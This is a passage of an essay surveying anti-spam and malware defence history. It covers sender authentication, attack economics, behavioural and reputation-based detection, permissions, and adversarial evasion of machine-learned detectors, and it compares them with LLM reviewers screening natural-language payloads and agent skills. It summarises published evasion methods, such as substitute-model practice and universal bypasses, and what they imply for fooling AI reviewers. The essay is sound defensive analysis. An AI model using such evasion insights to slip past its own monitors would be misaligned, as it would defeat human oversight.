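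Blacklists blocked mail based on the computer that sent it, but anyone could still put a false name in the "From" line. Two standards from the mid-2000s, SPF and DKIM, made this harder. Under SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the recipient's server can check against the domain. A message that passes these checks can still be spam, since a spammer can buy a domain and set up both correctly. But authentication helps because, once strangers can't easily forge a domain, a filter can build a reputation for it from its owner's behavior. The filter can then accept a bank's urgent message about an account but flag the same words from a domain registered yesterday.

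An LLM reviewer could use the same information when it can't tell from an instruction's wording whether the instruction is legitimate. But authentication identifies only the sender. A trusted colleague may forward a document that contains a stranger's payload, and the colleague's good reputation is no evidence about the stranger's text.

### Do the economics favour attackers?

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) starts from the fact that most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year, although criminals could exploit many of their habits. This seems to contradict the common claim that economics favour attackers because an attacker succeeds if the defender misses a single attack.

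Their explanation is that an attacker who targets millions of people must make a profit on average. Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. Someone who knows the name can open the account, so the weakness is real. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attacker could take from the accounts. An attack can therefore be sure to lose money overall even when many individual targets would be profitable, because the attacker can't tell in advance which ones they are. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts that protecting against every possible attack makes sense in high-assurance settings, but calls it entirely inappropriate for financially motivated crime against two billion internet users.

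The argument is weaker for attacks on carefully chosen victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks whose cost barely depends on the number of victims from attacks that require work on each one. An attacker who does that work must choose victims worth more than average, which is possible only if a few people are worth a great deal and the attacker can identify them. An agent that controls a company's payments could be such a target. Language models may also do some of the work on each victim cheaply, which could make attacks that used to lose money profitable.

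Spam allows a direct test, because Kanich and colleagues measured how much money it made. They infected eight of their own computers with Storm, which used them to relay orders to other infected machines. The researchers altered some of those orders so that the links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. In 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million messages linking to the researchers' imitation pharmacy. Twenty-eight visitors tried to place orders, which would have totaled $2,731.88.

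At the market rate of just under $80 per million messages, sending that much spam would have cost more than $25,000. The shop would probably have kept about half the revenue, so the spammer would have broken even only if sending had been about twenty times cheaper. Storm's operators kept sending it anyway, so Kanich and colleagues inferred that the operators were advertising their own products and did not pay the market rate. They estimated that the whole botnet's pharmacy spam brought in about $3.5 million a year before costs, but warned strongly against applying the results of one campaign to others.

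These results support both sides of the argument. Sending 350 million letters would have cost at least $87 million at the direct-mail prices of the time, so the business would have been hopeless by post. By email, the spammers made money even though nearly everyone ignored the spam or never saw it. But their profit margin seems to have been thin, and Kanich and colleagues thought new defences could hurt the business.

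In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the point where a defence would hurt spammers most. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, and they bought goods from the advertised shops to see who handled the money. A single sale could involve many services. In one October example, a botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra linking to a domain registered in Russia. A server in Brazil displayed the shop, another in Turkey took the order, a bank in Azerbaijan received the payment, and the pills arrived from Chennai in India ten days later.

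Most of these services were easy to replace. Domains cost under $1 each in bulk, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Banks were harder to replace. Three of them handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods the spam advertised. A new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly accept the business. Levchenko and colleagues argued that card issuers could update a blacklist of such banks faster than spammers could find new ones, and called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

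Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar. Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the sellers' bank accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales networks over two years and found that a focused campaign had devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful campaigns against online pharmacies had a smaller effect, though some networks closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment. A seller could replace a lost domain within minutes for a few dollars, but a seller who lost a bank account could forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars the bank was withholding and spend weeks finding another. The surviving sellers adopted countermeasures, so defenders had to continue their campaigns.

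Spammers could reword every message, but their customers still had to pay by card, and working around that requirement cost far more than evading a content filter. Natural-language payloads don't always have an equivalent requirement. A thief who wants documents or passwords needs only somewhere to send them, and a domain is as cheap for the thief as it was for spammers. A payload that makes an agent buy something or transfer money is closer to spam, because the money has to reach an account the thief can use.

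## From the late 1990s: judging programs by behaviour, origin and permissions

Anti-spam campaigners could target card payments, which spammers could not change by rewording their messages. Malware researchers likewise wanted evidence that an attacker could not change just by rewriting a file. They watched what a program did when it ran, counted how many computers had a copy, and checked who had published it. Other defenders limited what programs were allowed to do, so that malware that escaped detection would cause less damage.

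### Why reading the code was not enough

By the mid-2000s, some research detectors searched a program's instructions for a template of malicious behaviour, such as finding its own file and copying it elsewhere, rather than just matching its bytes. Attackers could not evade these detectors by renaming registers or adding useless instructions. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) tested whether a determined attacker could still hide from such a detector.

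Researchers rewrote three worms with an automatic tool and checked that the worms still worked. Before the rewriting, a template-based detector and four commercial scanners recognised all three. Afterwards, the template-based detector and two of the commercial scanners missed all three. The other two scanners missed one worm each, and did better only because their signatures included data stored in the files.

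The test covered only three worms, and nobody had yet found these techniques in real malware. But one version of the rewriting is provably hard to undo for any detector that only reads code, for much the same reason that Spinellis's virus is hard to detect, and this proof does not depend on the sample. With a simpler version, the code of ordinary Linux programs grew to a little over three times its size on average, and programs that compute heavily took about 50% longer to run. Those increases hardly matter to an attacker whose code runs on other people's computers. A scanner could treat disguised code as suspicious, but legitimate companies disguise their code too.

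Most such disguises stop working when the program runs, so Moser and colleagues called dynamic analysis, which studies programs as they run, a "necessary complement" to reading the code. Generic decryption already ran suspect files, but only to uncover hidden code that a signature could match. A detector could also judge what the program did as it ran.

### Learning what is normal

A program opens a file, sends data or starts another program by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed recording the system calls a program normally makes and looking for departures from that pattern.

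Suppose a program normally makes the calls open, read, map, map, open, check limit, map, close. The method records which calls appear one, two and three places after each call. If a later run has "open" in place of the second "map", four of that run's 18 pairs of calls are missing from the record, a mismatch of 22%. The method needs no description of any attack and does not use the program's code.

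Forrest and colleagues tried it mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs, so normal behaviour was very regular. In successful attacks, between 0.3% and 5.3% of the sequences were abnormal. However, a harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other, produced 1.6% to 2.3%. Some successful attacks produced less than that, so no threshold on this measure could catch every attack without also flagging the fault. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss attacks that use only normal sequences, and intruders who log in to somebody else's account.

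One advantage of the method was that each organisation would have its own record of normal behaviour, depending on its software and how people used it. An attack that went unnoticed at one organisation might stand out at another. This would make private testing of the kind Scan4You later sold much less useful, because attackers wouldn't have their target's record to test against.

Differences in how harmless programs behave also cause false alarms. In *AccessMiner*, Lanzi, Balzarotti and colleagues (2010) recorded more than 1.5 billion system calls from 242 applications on ten computers in normal use. They built a detector that looked for short sequences of calls found in malware but never in the harmless programs used for training. At settings that caught most malware, it flagged almost 40% of the harmless applications on a computer left out of its training. Requiring a larger number of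 suspicious sequences before raising an alarm lowered that figure, but also sharply reduced detection. All but two of the 242 applications produced sequences that no other application did, so an unfamiliar sequence was weak evidence that a program was malicious.

This detector differed from the one for sendmail, which learned the behaviour of one program at a time. Lanzi and colleagues complained more broadly that researchers usually measured false positives on a few programs that they ran briefly themselves, which made their detectors seem better than they would be on real computers.

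Their alternative ignored the order of calls and recorded which folders and system settings programs changed. Harmless programs mostly write to their own folders and temporary ones, whereas malware often tampers with other programs or with Windows. A detector using this difference caught a substantial fraction of malware with very few false alarms. It would miss malware that leaves other programs and Windows alone, such as a program that sends spam only until the computer restarts.

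### Following the data

Information-flow tracking also judges behaviour, by following data from where a program reads it to where it goes. In 2007 researchers built a prototype that ran Windows inside an emulator. Scripts typed text and passwords into trusted programs and visited websites, while the emulator marked this data and followed every copy. An unknown program that read a marked password was suspicious, however its code was written.

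The prototype flagged all 42 malicious programs in its test and 3 of 56 harmless ones. Two of the three were personal firewalls, which inspect network traffic much as an eavesdropper does. The third resembled spyware because it stored web pages in advance to speed up browsing. The tracking accurately recorded what these programs did with the data, but not why. It also made the computer about 20 times slower, which was acceptable in a laboratory but not in everyday use.

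In *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) considered information flow tracking quite robust for detecting attacks on honest software, but found several difficulties in applying it to software that may itself be malicious. Malware writers, unlike people who write honest software, have a reason to break the tracking.

In 2009 Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues moved the slow part of malware detection off the user's computer (*Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host*). They ran known malware in an emulator with full tracking and turned the results into a behaviour graph. Each point is a system call, and an arrow joins two calls if the second uses something the first produced. The Allaple worm, for example, copied itself into the Windows system folder and then started the copy, so an arrow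 leads from creating the file to running it. Adding irrelevant calls, or reordering calls that do not depend on each other, leaves the graph unchanged.

The scanner on the user's computer monitored only system calls. To check an arrow between two calls without tracking all the data, it calculated what value the second call should receive, using a formula or a piece of code taken from the original malware. If the call received that value, the data had probably flowed as it did in the original malware. The scanner slowed most everyday tasks by less than 10%, but compiling software took 39.8% longer.

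| Test samples | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Variants present in the training set | 155 | 92% |
| Other variants of the same families | 108 | 23% |
| All | 263 | 64% |

Behaviour graphs therefore worked well for detecting copies of a known variant, but poorly for detecting relatives that did something different. Changing a worm's actions takes more manual work than changing its appearance, so Kolbitsch and colleagues argued that the method would make attackers work harder. It raised no false alarms on five common programs, including two web browsers, but raised them on all five when the researchers skipped the check on data flow. Five programs are too few to answer the objection that Lanzi and colleagues raised a year later.

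### Endpoint products and the cost of their mistakes

During the 2010s, companies began to buy endpoint detection and response products, which apply behaviour monitoring across a whole organisation. Software on each computer, or endpoint, records events such as programs starting, files changing and network connections opening. The software sends these records to a central service, where automatic rules and human analysts look for suspicious combinations. The product can stop a program or cut a computer off from the network. Analysts can also search old records when they learn of a new attack, so they may catch an intruder who passed the first check days earlier.

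This second chance is probably a greater advance than any single detection rule. A scanner stops once it has approved a file, but a monitor keeps collecting evidence for as long as the attacker is active. That evidence can be ambiguous, though. Intruders often use the same tools as the organisation's administrators, such as programs for running scripts or controlling computers remotely, so each action looks like ordinary work. The same was true of the intruder with a borrowed account, whom Forrest and colleagues expected to miss.

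Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST test commercial products against current malware, and the leading products routinely block nearly all of it. The scores help identify bad products, but like other static evaluations, they provide little evidence of how well a good product would stop an attacker who has practised against it.

Software that monitors a whole computer also needs extensive privileges, so its mistakes can do serious damage. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a leading maker of such software, sent its customers a faulty update to its detection data. Part of CrowdStrike's software runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the entire computer. About 8.5 million computers crashed, though no attacker was involved. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. An estimate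 of a detector's benefit should therefore account for the damage it can do when it fails, which grows with the number of computers that receive the same update at once.

### Running a sample before releasing it

An email service or app store can run a suspicious file in a sandbox, such as an emulator, and record what the file does before anyone receives it. The recipient's computer does none of the work, so the sandbox can use slow methods such as information-flow tracking.

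A sandbox can also undo packing. *Eureka* describes a system that runs a packed program and monitors it from the operating system's kernel. At intervals, the system uses statistics on short sequences of bytes in memory to check whether the program has finished unpacking itself. When the memory contents look stable, the system saves them and passes them to a disassembler, which translates the bytes into readable instructions. An analyst, or a detector that reads code, can then examine the unpacked program. The method doesn't require knowing which packer the attacker used, so it helps with packers that never leave the attacker's server.

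Deciding when to stop was also a problem for generic decryption. *Eureka* lists four kinds of evasion that can defeat unpackers: several layers of packing, code that appears only a part at a time, checks for a virtual machine, and checks for an emulator. The last two are examples of a wider problem, malware that stays inactive when it may be under observation. Kolbitsch and colleagues called this the fundamental limitation of all dynamic approaches. Some of their own training samples did nothing of interest while the researchers were extracting behaviour graphs, although the same samples had been active during an earlier selection.

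An observed theft is therefore strong evidence against a program, but an uneventful run is only weak evidence in its favour. Longer runs and more realistic test computers strengthen that weak evidence, but they also make every check slower and more expensive, and the great majority of checks involve harmless files.

### Why a new file became suspicious

Reputation systems use evidence from outside the file. Symantec (2009) described a score based on who used a file, how many people had it, how old it was and where it came from, but not on its contents. Legitimate programs tend to gain users over time, whereas each version of malware that changes for every victim exists on only one or two computers.

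*Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) described how Symantec calculated part of this score. Customers who agreed to take part sent the company anonymous lists of the programs on their computers. The researchers built a network of about 48 million machines and 903 million files, with 37 billion links showing which machine had which file. They already knew whether some of the files were good or bad, and had a separate reputation score for each machine.

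The method, belief propagation, passes probabilities along the links. Each link carries very little weight. Chau and colleagues assumed that a machine and a file on it are both good, or both bad, with a probability of 0.501, and that they differ with a probability of 0.499. A machine that is certainly good therefore multiplies the odds that a file is good by 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004. For a file found on n such machines,

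final odds = starting odds × 1.004^n

Three machines improve the odds by about 1%, whereas a thousand improve them more than fiftyfold. In practice no machine is certain to be good, and machines with poor reputations lower the odds. The starting odds also depend on how common the file is. The system then uses the files' scores to adjust the machines' reputations, and scores the files again.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, Polonium detected 87% of the malware found on at least four machines. For files on two or three machines it detected only 48%, which Chau and colleagues considered too low to be usable. About 850 million of the 903 million files had appeared on just one machine. Some were probably malware made for one victim, but others were legitimate programs that Windows had altered during installation. The researchers suggested calling a new file "unknown" until several machines had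 reported it.

Symantec's analysts also tested Polonium on files that customers were then encountering. Adding it to the company's other methods raised the detection rate by ten percentage points, again with 1% false positives. This result is more informative than the 87% figure because it measures what reputation added to existing defences on current files. But Symantec was evaluating its own product, and a 1% false-positive rate would be a serious nuisance if the other methods did not correct most of the errors.

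The number of files kept growing. *Guilt by Association*, a 2014 study of the same kind of data, covered 119 million machines and 10.1 billion files, about two and a half times as many machines and eleven times as many files as the earlier study. A system that judges a file only after collecting a lot of information about it would be unable to judge most of them.

In 2011, Microsoft added a reputation check to SmartScreen, the security filter in its Internet Explorer 9 browser, to warn people about unknown files. According to Microsoft's *What is phishing?*, the service may look up a downloaded file's hash and digital signature, and it warns the user if the file has no established reputation. This made it harder for attackers to evade detection by changing the file for each victim, because every copy was then unknown. If they sent everyone the same file, antivirus companies could soon write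 a detection signature for it.

Microsoft's *SmartScreen Application Reputation in IE9* reports that 1 in 14 downloaded programs, or about 7%, later proved to be malware. On any given day, a user who ignored the "unknown" warning ran a 25% to 70% risk of infection, so 30% to 75% of the ignored warnings were false alarms. Most detectors of rare events have a higher share of false alarms. Microsoft's *Stranger Danger* estimated that most people would see only two or three warnings a year, whereas earlier browsers had shown one for every program. Microsoft also stated that SmartScreen as a whole blocked 90% to 99% of malware that relied on tricking people into downloading it.

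All these figures came from Microsoft, the company selling the browser, and a competitor disputed what they meant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sophos researcher questions Microsoft's claims on infected downloads* reported that Chester Wisniewski of the antivirus company Sophos pointed out that if 90% of downloads caused no warning, one in ten still did. He also noted that SmartScreen could not stop malware that entered through a flaw in another program, such as Adobe Reader, and that Microsoft had published no data on how often this happened.

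Google added a similar check to its Chrome browser. *CAMP* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) reports that the browser decided on most downloads by itself and checked the rest with a Google server. Over six months, 200 million users sent eight to ten million requests a day, and the system detected about five million malware downloads a month, roughly 2% of the requests. The reported accuracy was close to 99%, but accuracy also counts correct verdicts on harmless files. If 2% of files are malicious, a system that approves everything is 98% accurate, so the reported accuracy alone does not establish a high detection rate.

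Reputation still made the attacker's main technique, constant variation, a reason for suspicion, which better reading of a program could not do. It also cast suspicion on honest developers' new programs, which were just as unknown. An LLM reviewer could use reputation to judge agent skills, since many users install the same version of a popular skill. It would be much less help with email, where rare text is normal because nearly every message is new.

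### Signatures and approved programs

Software publishers can also build a reputation. With code signing, a publisher uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to a program, and a certificate from a recognised authority links the key to the publisher's name. The user's computer can then check that the named publisher signed the program and that nobody has changed it since. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer 9 Security Part 2* explains that SmartScreen could attach a reputation to a signature as well as to a single file. A publisher with a good record could therefore release an update without having to build a new reputation for it.

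A valid signature shows that the signer had the publisher's key, but the key may have been stolen. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, carried signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders added a back door to an update of SolarWinds' network management software before the company signed it, so the signature was genuine and thousands of customers installed the update. The authority that issued a certificate can revoke it, but only after someone notices that the key was stolen, and revocation can also affect the publisher's legitimate programs.

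Allow-listing is stricter because the computer runs only approved programs, which administrators may identify by hash, publisher or location. A new malicious file does not run even if every scanner would pass it, so producing another variant does not help the attacker. This works well for a cash machine or a factory controller, which runs the same few programs for years. On an office computer, somebody has to approve each new program and update, and pressure from users tends to lengthen the list. The list also has to include some general tools, such as those that run scripts, and an intruder can misuse them without installing anything.

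### Limiting the damage from a miss

Behaviour monitoring and reputation try to distinguish malicious programs from harmless ones, while permissions restrict all programs. On a modern phone, each app runs in its own sandbox and can't read another app's private files. It needs permission to access the camera, location or contacts. A malicious game that passes the app store's checks still can't read the banking app's data unless it exploits a flaw in the phone's operating system.

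Lanzi and colleagues drew this distinction when they compared their detector with SELinux, a Linux system that gives each program a list of the resources it may use. SELinux policies are meant to minimise the harm a compromised program can do, whereas their detector was meant to identify malicious programs. A restriction can work without anyone deciding whether a program is malicious, so it avoids the difficulty with firewalls that look like eavesdroppers. But administrators have to know what each program needs, and a policy that is too tight breaks legitimate work. If users make the decision instead, they may grant whatever an app requests just to get it working.

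An invented example shows how restrictions and detection combine. Suppose an organisation faces A attacks a year, blocks a share d of them, and loses H from each one that succeeds. Its expected loss is

A × (1 − d) × H

Suppose an organisation faces 1,000 attacks a year, detects 95% of them and loses $10,000 from each one it misses. It loses $500,000 a year. If attackers rewrite their malware until only half of it is detected, the loss rises to $5 million. Permissions can limit the damage from each missed attack, and rewriting a file does not change that limit. If they reduce the damage to $1,000, the yearly loss falls back to $500,000, even though the detector still misses half the attacks.

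Attackers can look for gaps in the permissions instead, and permissions can't remove access that a program needs to do its job. A skill that fills in PDF forms has to read the form, even if its author is malicious. But if the skill can fill in the form offline, the agent's owner can block its internet access, and the malicious version then has no direct way to send the copy to the stranger.

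## 2004 to 2024: machine-learned malware detectors and attackers who adapted to them

While some defenders turned to reputation and permissions, others tried to build scanners that could judge a file nobody had analysed yet. To build a learned detector, developers collect many files that people or other scanners have labelled malicious or harmless. Software turns each file into a list of numbers, called features, such as its size or how often a certain keyword appears. A learning algorithm then finds a rule that scores malicious files higher than harmless ones, and the detector flags any new file whose score passes a threshold.

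Such a rule was attractive because it might also cover variants that did not exist during training. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, written by an organiser of a contest in fooling these detectors, calls machine learning "much less brittle" than signatures because it can generalise to new samples and polymorphic strains. Test scores seemed to support this. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) cites accuracies of 99.58% for a Windows malware detector and over 99.9% for a PDF malware detector, both from static evaluations, in which no attacker responded to the detector.

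### Detection as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had already explained why such scores might not last. Nearly all learning methods assume that using a detector does not change the data. Spammers break this assumption because they change their messages in response to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues therefore described filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and rewards.

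Their filter, a common type called naive Bayes, learns how much more often each word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. It scores an email by adding up the evidence from its words:

score = Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The spammer pays for every change to an email and earns a reward if the email gets through. The spammer's best move is the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, as long as it costs less than the reward. A filter that knows the spammer's costs can work out the same move. For each incoming email x′, it asks which original spam messages x the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

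P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

An innocent-looking email can then count as suspicious because it is what a disguised spam message would look like.

The researchers tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages at first, and all 481 once the simulated spammer adapted. The second filter, designed to account for these changes, missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. In another version of the game, where the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the second filter missed 164.

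Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both players knew everything about each other, though they admitted this was unlikely in practice. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. They found efficient ways to do this for simple filters and tested them on spam.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, it never settled. The retrained filter treated the spammer's camouflage words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The words then appeared mainly in legitimate mail, so the next filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer still did better in every round than one that wasn't.

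### Two PDF detectors

PDFrate was a research service that classified any PDF sent to it. It calculated 202 features of the file and gave them to 1,000 decision trees. The file's score was the share of trees that classified it as malicious. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked the live service with modified versions of 100 malicious files. The originals were in PDFrate's training data, and 97 of them scored 100%.

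The researchers varied what the attacker knew. In the hardest case, the attacker knew many of the features but didn't have PDFrate's training data or learning algorithm, and had to practise on a substitute built without them. In the easiest case, the attacker had both. The researchers submitted only the finished files to PDFrate and used a separate service to check that they were still malicious. Median scores fell to between 28% and 42%, depending on the attack. With a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed in five of the six tests.

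The best attack with full knowledge lowered the median only about six points more than the best attack in the hardest case. This makes it less likely that a marketplace can protect an LLM reviewer just by keeping it on its own servers, since practising on a substitute was enough here. However, PDFrate's makers had published most of its features, and Šrndić and Laskov knew of no technique for an attacker who didn't know the features.

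PDFrate's makers had proposed defending it by adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. This worked when the real attack matched the expected one exactly, but it gave almost no benefit against other attacks, and detection accuracy fell below 10%.

Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed with much less knowledge of the detector. Their automatic search used only the score that a detector gave each file, while a sandbox confirmed that the altered files still behaved maliciously. They attacked Hidost and a copy of PDFrate. Hidost's makers had designed it to resist evasion, and had reported that the strongest imitation of harmless files they could conceive raised its misses only from 28 to 30 in 5,000. For each of 500 malicious files, the search found versions that evaded each detector. On one ordinary desktop PC, it took about a week for PDFrate and two days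 for Hidost.

The Hidost result was somewhat too high. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that the search program had calculated Hidost's features wrongly. With the error corrected, 84 of 100 test files evaded Hidost. The search also had advantages that a real attacker might lack: unlimited attempts, exact scores instead of verdicts, and a detector that never learned from those attempts.

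Both detectors had learned to recognize malware authors' habits as well as features that malware needs. Tong and colleagues give the example of whether a PDF lists its author. This detail may separate malicious from harmless files very well in a test collection because malware authors have been lazy about it, but an attacker can easily change it. A detector can therefore be highly accurate on every known attack and still depend on evidence that attackers can easily remove.

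### A commercial product and a contest

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reported a similar weakness in Cylance's antivirus software, which businesses were using. A single alteration let many unrelated malicious programs get past the software. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the alteration worked for all of the ten leading malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Skylight had not told Cylance before publishing, according to Loeb's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (2019).

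CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, put the success rate at about 85% and noted that Cylance's own tests gave 50%. It judged that the attack would take little effort either way, since attackers didn't have to rewrite the malware.

A missing signature usually lets through one family of malware, but a bias in a learned model can let through hundreds of unrelated programs. Xu and colleagues' search had to find a disguise for each file, whereas Skylight could reuse the same alteration. An attacker who knows of such a flaw needs very little effort to produce each new variant, and the detector catches fewer of them.

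Contests offered a more orderly way to look for weaknesses. According to the security company CUJO AI (2020), the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition began in August 2019 at the hacker conference DEF CON, where contestants had full access to the detectors. In 2020 one team got past all three competing models, including one it had submitted itself, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. In 2021 the prize for best defence went to the model that allowed the fewest evasions in the attack round that followed, so defenders could not choose which attacks would count (MRG Effitas, 2021).

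The contests tested malware detectors that classified files without running them. A complete security product may also monitor behaviour and check a file's reputation, so the contests don't measure how well such a product performs.

### Changing the numbers and changing the program

In many academic tests, researchers altered a detector's input numbers directly, without building a file that had those numbers. This can give misleading results. PDFrate's makers simulated an attack this way and saw detection drop sharply. When Šrndić and Laskov carried out the same attack on real files, it was ineffective, because changing one property of a PDF also changed others.

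Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, described the difference in general terms. An attack in feature space changes the numbers, and an attack in problem space changes the program itself. If x is the program's original list of numbers and δ is the change that the attacker wants, the altered program will have the numbers

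x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects of altering a real program. The attacker also faces four constraints. Only some changes are available, and the program must still do what it did before. It has to look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the changes must survive any cleaning that the defender does first, such as removing code that never runs.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack that respected these constraints. They used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and two detectors. One was DREBIN, a well-known research detector that reads an app's code and settings. The other, Sec-SVM, was a hardened version of DREBIN that limits the weight of any single feature, so that an attacker has to change more of them. Even without an attack, Sec-SVM recognised only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test, while DREBIN recognised 5,330.

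Every altered app that the researchers' tool produced evaded the detector it targeted, either DREBIN or Sec-SVM, and each app took only a few minutes on average. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the tool crashed, and the simulated attacker knew everything about the detector. The researchers checked that altered apps installed and started, and relied on the design of the changes to keep the malicious behaviour intact. Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features, but this gave little protection because the attacker could make the extra changes easily.

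Tong and colleagues had more success by looking for what they called conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. These features are a measurable form of the invariant that generic decryption relied on. Tong and colleagues identified eight conserved features among the 6,087 used by the version of Hidost that Xu and colleagues had attacked.

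They then strengthened the detector by retraining it in rounds. In each round, a simulated attacker altered malicious examples until they evaded the detector, and the researchers added the altered examples to the training data. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files for which a corrected version of Xu and colleagues' search found no version that evaded the detector.

| Training | Hidost, older version | Hidost, newer version |
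|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on altered numbers | 62% | 70% |
| Retrained on altered numbers, with conserved features held fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Retrained on files from the search itself | 96% | 98% |

Retraining on the search itself appeared to protect detectors very well against that search, but not against other attacks. When tested against a different method, called MalGAN, these detectors caught nothing in most cases, while those trained with conserved features caught everything. MalGAN altered only numbers rather than actual files, but an attacker could probably have made the same changes in real files. Another attack exploited gaps in what Hidost measured and made every version less effective, which led Tong and colleagues to suspect that detectors of this type may be inherently hard to strengthen.

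A detector that used only the eight conserved features withstood the search completely, but at a false-positive rate of 4% it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Harmless PDFs have some of the same features, so these features alone were not enough to identify malware. They were more useful in training, where they kept the simulated attacker from making changes that would break a real attack. Even so, the newer Hidost lost some accuracy at very low false-positive rates, which matter most when nearly all files are harmless.

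Tong and colleagues suggest that a link or an attachment could be a conserved feature in spam. The counterpart in a natural-language payload might be the destination for stolen data.

### Detectors that went out of date

Detectors also get worse when nobody targets them specifically, because malware and legitimate software both change. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this decay on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

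Researchers had usually shuffled their files, trained a detector on one part and tested it on the rest. With shuffled data, a detector can train on malware from 2016 and be tested on related malware from 2015, an advantage no detector has in real use. Pendlebury and colleagues instead trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. They compared DREBIN with MaMaDroid, which examines how the parts of an app call one another.

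The results use the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right, p, with the detection rate, d:

F1 = 2pd / (p + d)

A perfect detector scores 1.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 90% malicious | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled, 10% malicious | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| In order of date, 10% malicious | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The first row resembles the conditions behind MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99, which came from a collection that was 86% malware. With so much malware, false alarms hardly affect the score. The drop between the last two rows comes from ordering the apps by date, and it is mostly due to malware the detectors missed. Over the two years, about three-quarters of each detector's alarms were correct on average, but DREBIN caught only 48% of the malware and MaMaDroid only 20%.

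An operator can slow the decay by labelling new apps and retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues tried labelling only the apps whose classifications were least certain. Labelling 1% of the apps each month, or 709 over two years, raised DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling 5%, or 3,589 apps, raised it to 0.78, and labelling all 71,988 raised it to only 0.82. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand, so the three options would take about 9, 45 and 900 days. The experiment assumed that correct labels were available every month, but antivirus verdicts on a new app can take about a year to stabilise.

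Decay of this kind and deliberate evasion overlap, but retraining on recent data doesn't solve both. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that methods for handling gradual change don't account for data that changes because of the detector. A later extension, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

*EMBER2024* (2025) gave researchers better data for such tests. It covers more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files in six formats, with a separate challenge set of malware that a group of antivirus products at first missed. A score on the challenge set is more informative than one on ordinary malware, which may include many files that are easy to catch. The evaluation is still static, because the files got past other products, not the detector under test. The paper studies evasive malware and newly emerging families and calls for more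 research on robust detectors, so the problem was still open twenty years after Dalvi and colleagues' game.

Testing an LLM reviewer on published attacks that were already in its training data has the same flaw as testing a malware detector on shuffled samples, and it is an easy mistake to make.

### How adaptive evaluation became the standard

The rules for testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it came largely from research on images. An attacker can often make a program misidentify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Many researchers proposed detectors for adversarial examples and tested these detectors on examples made to fool an undefended program.

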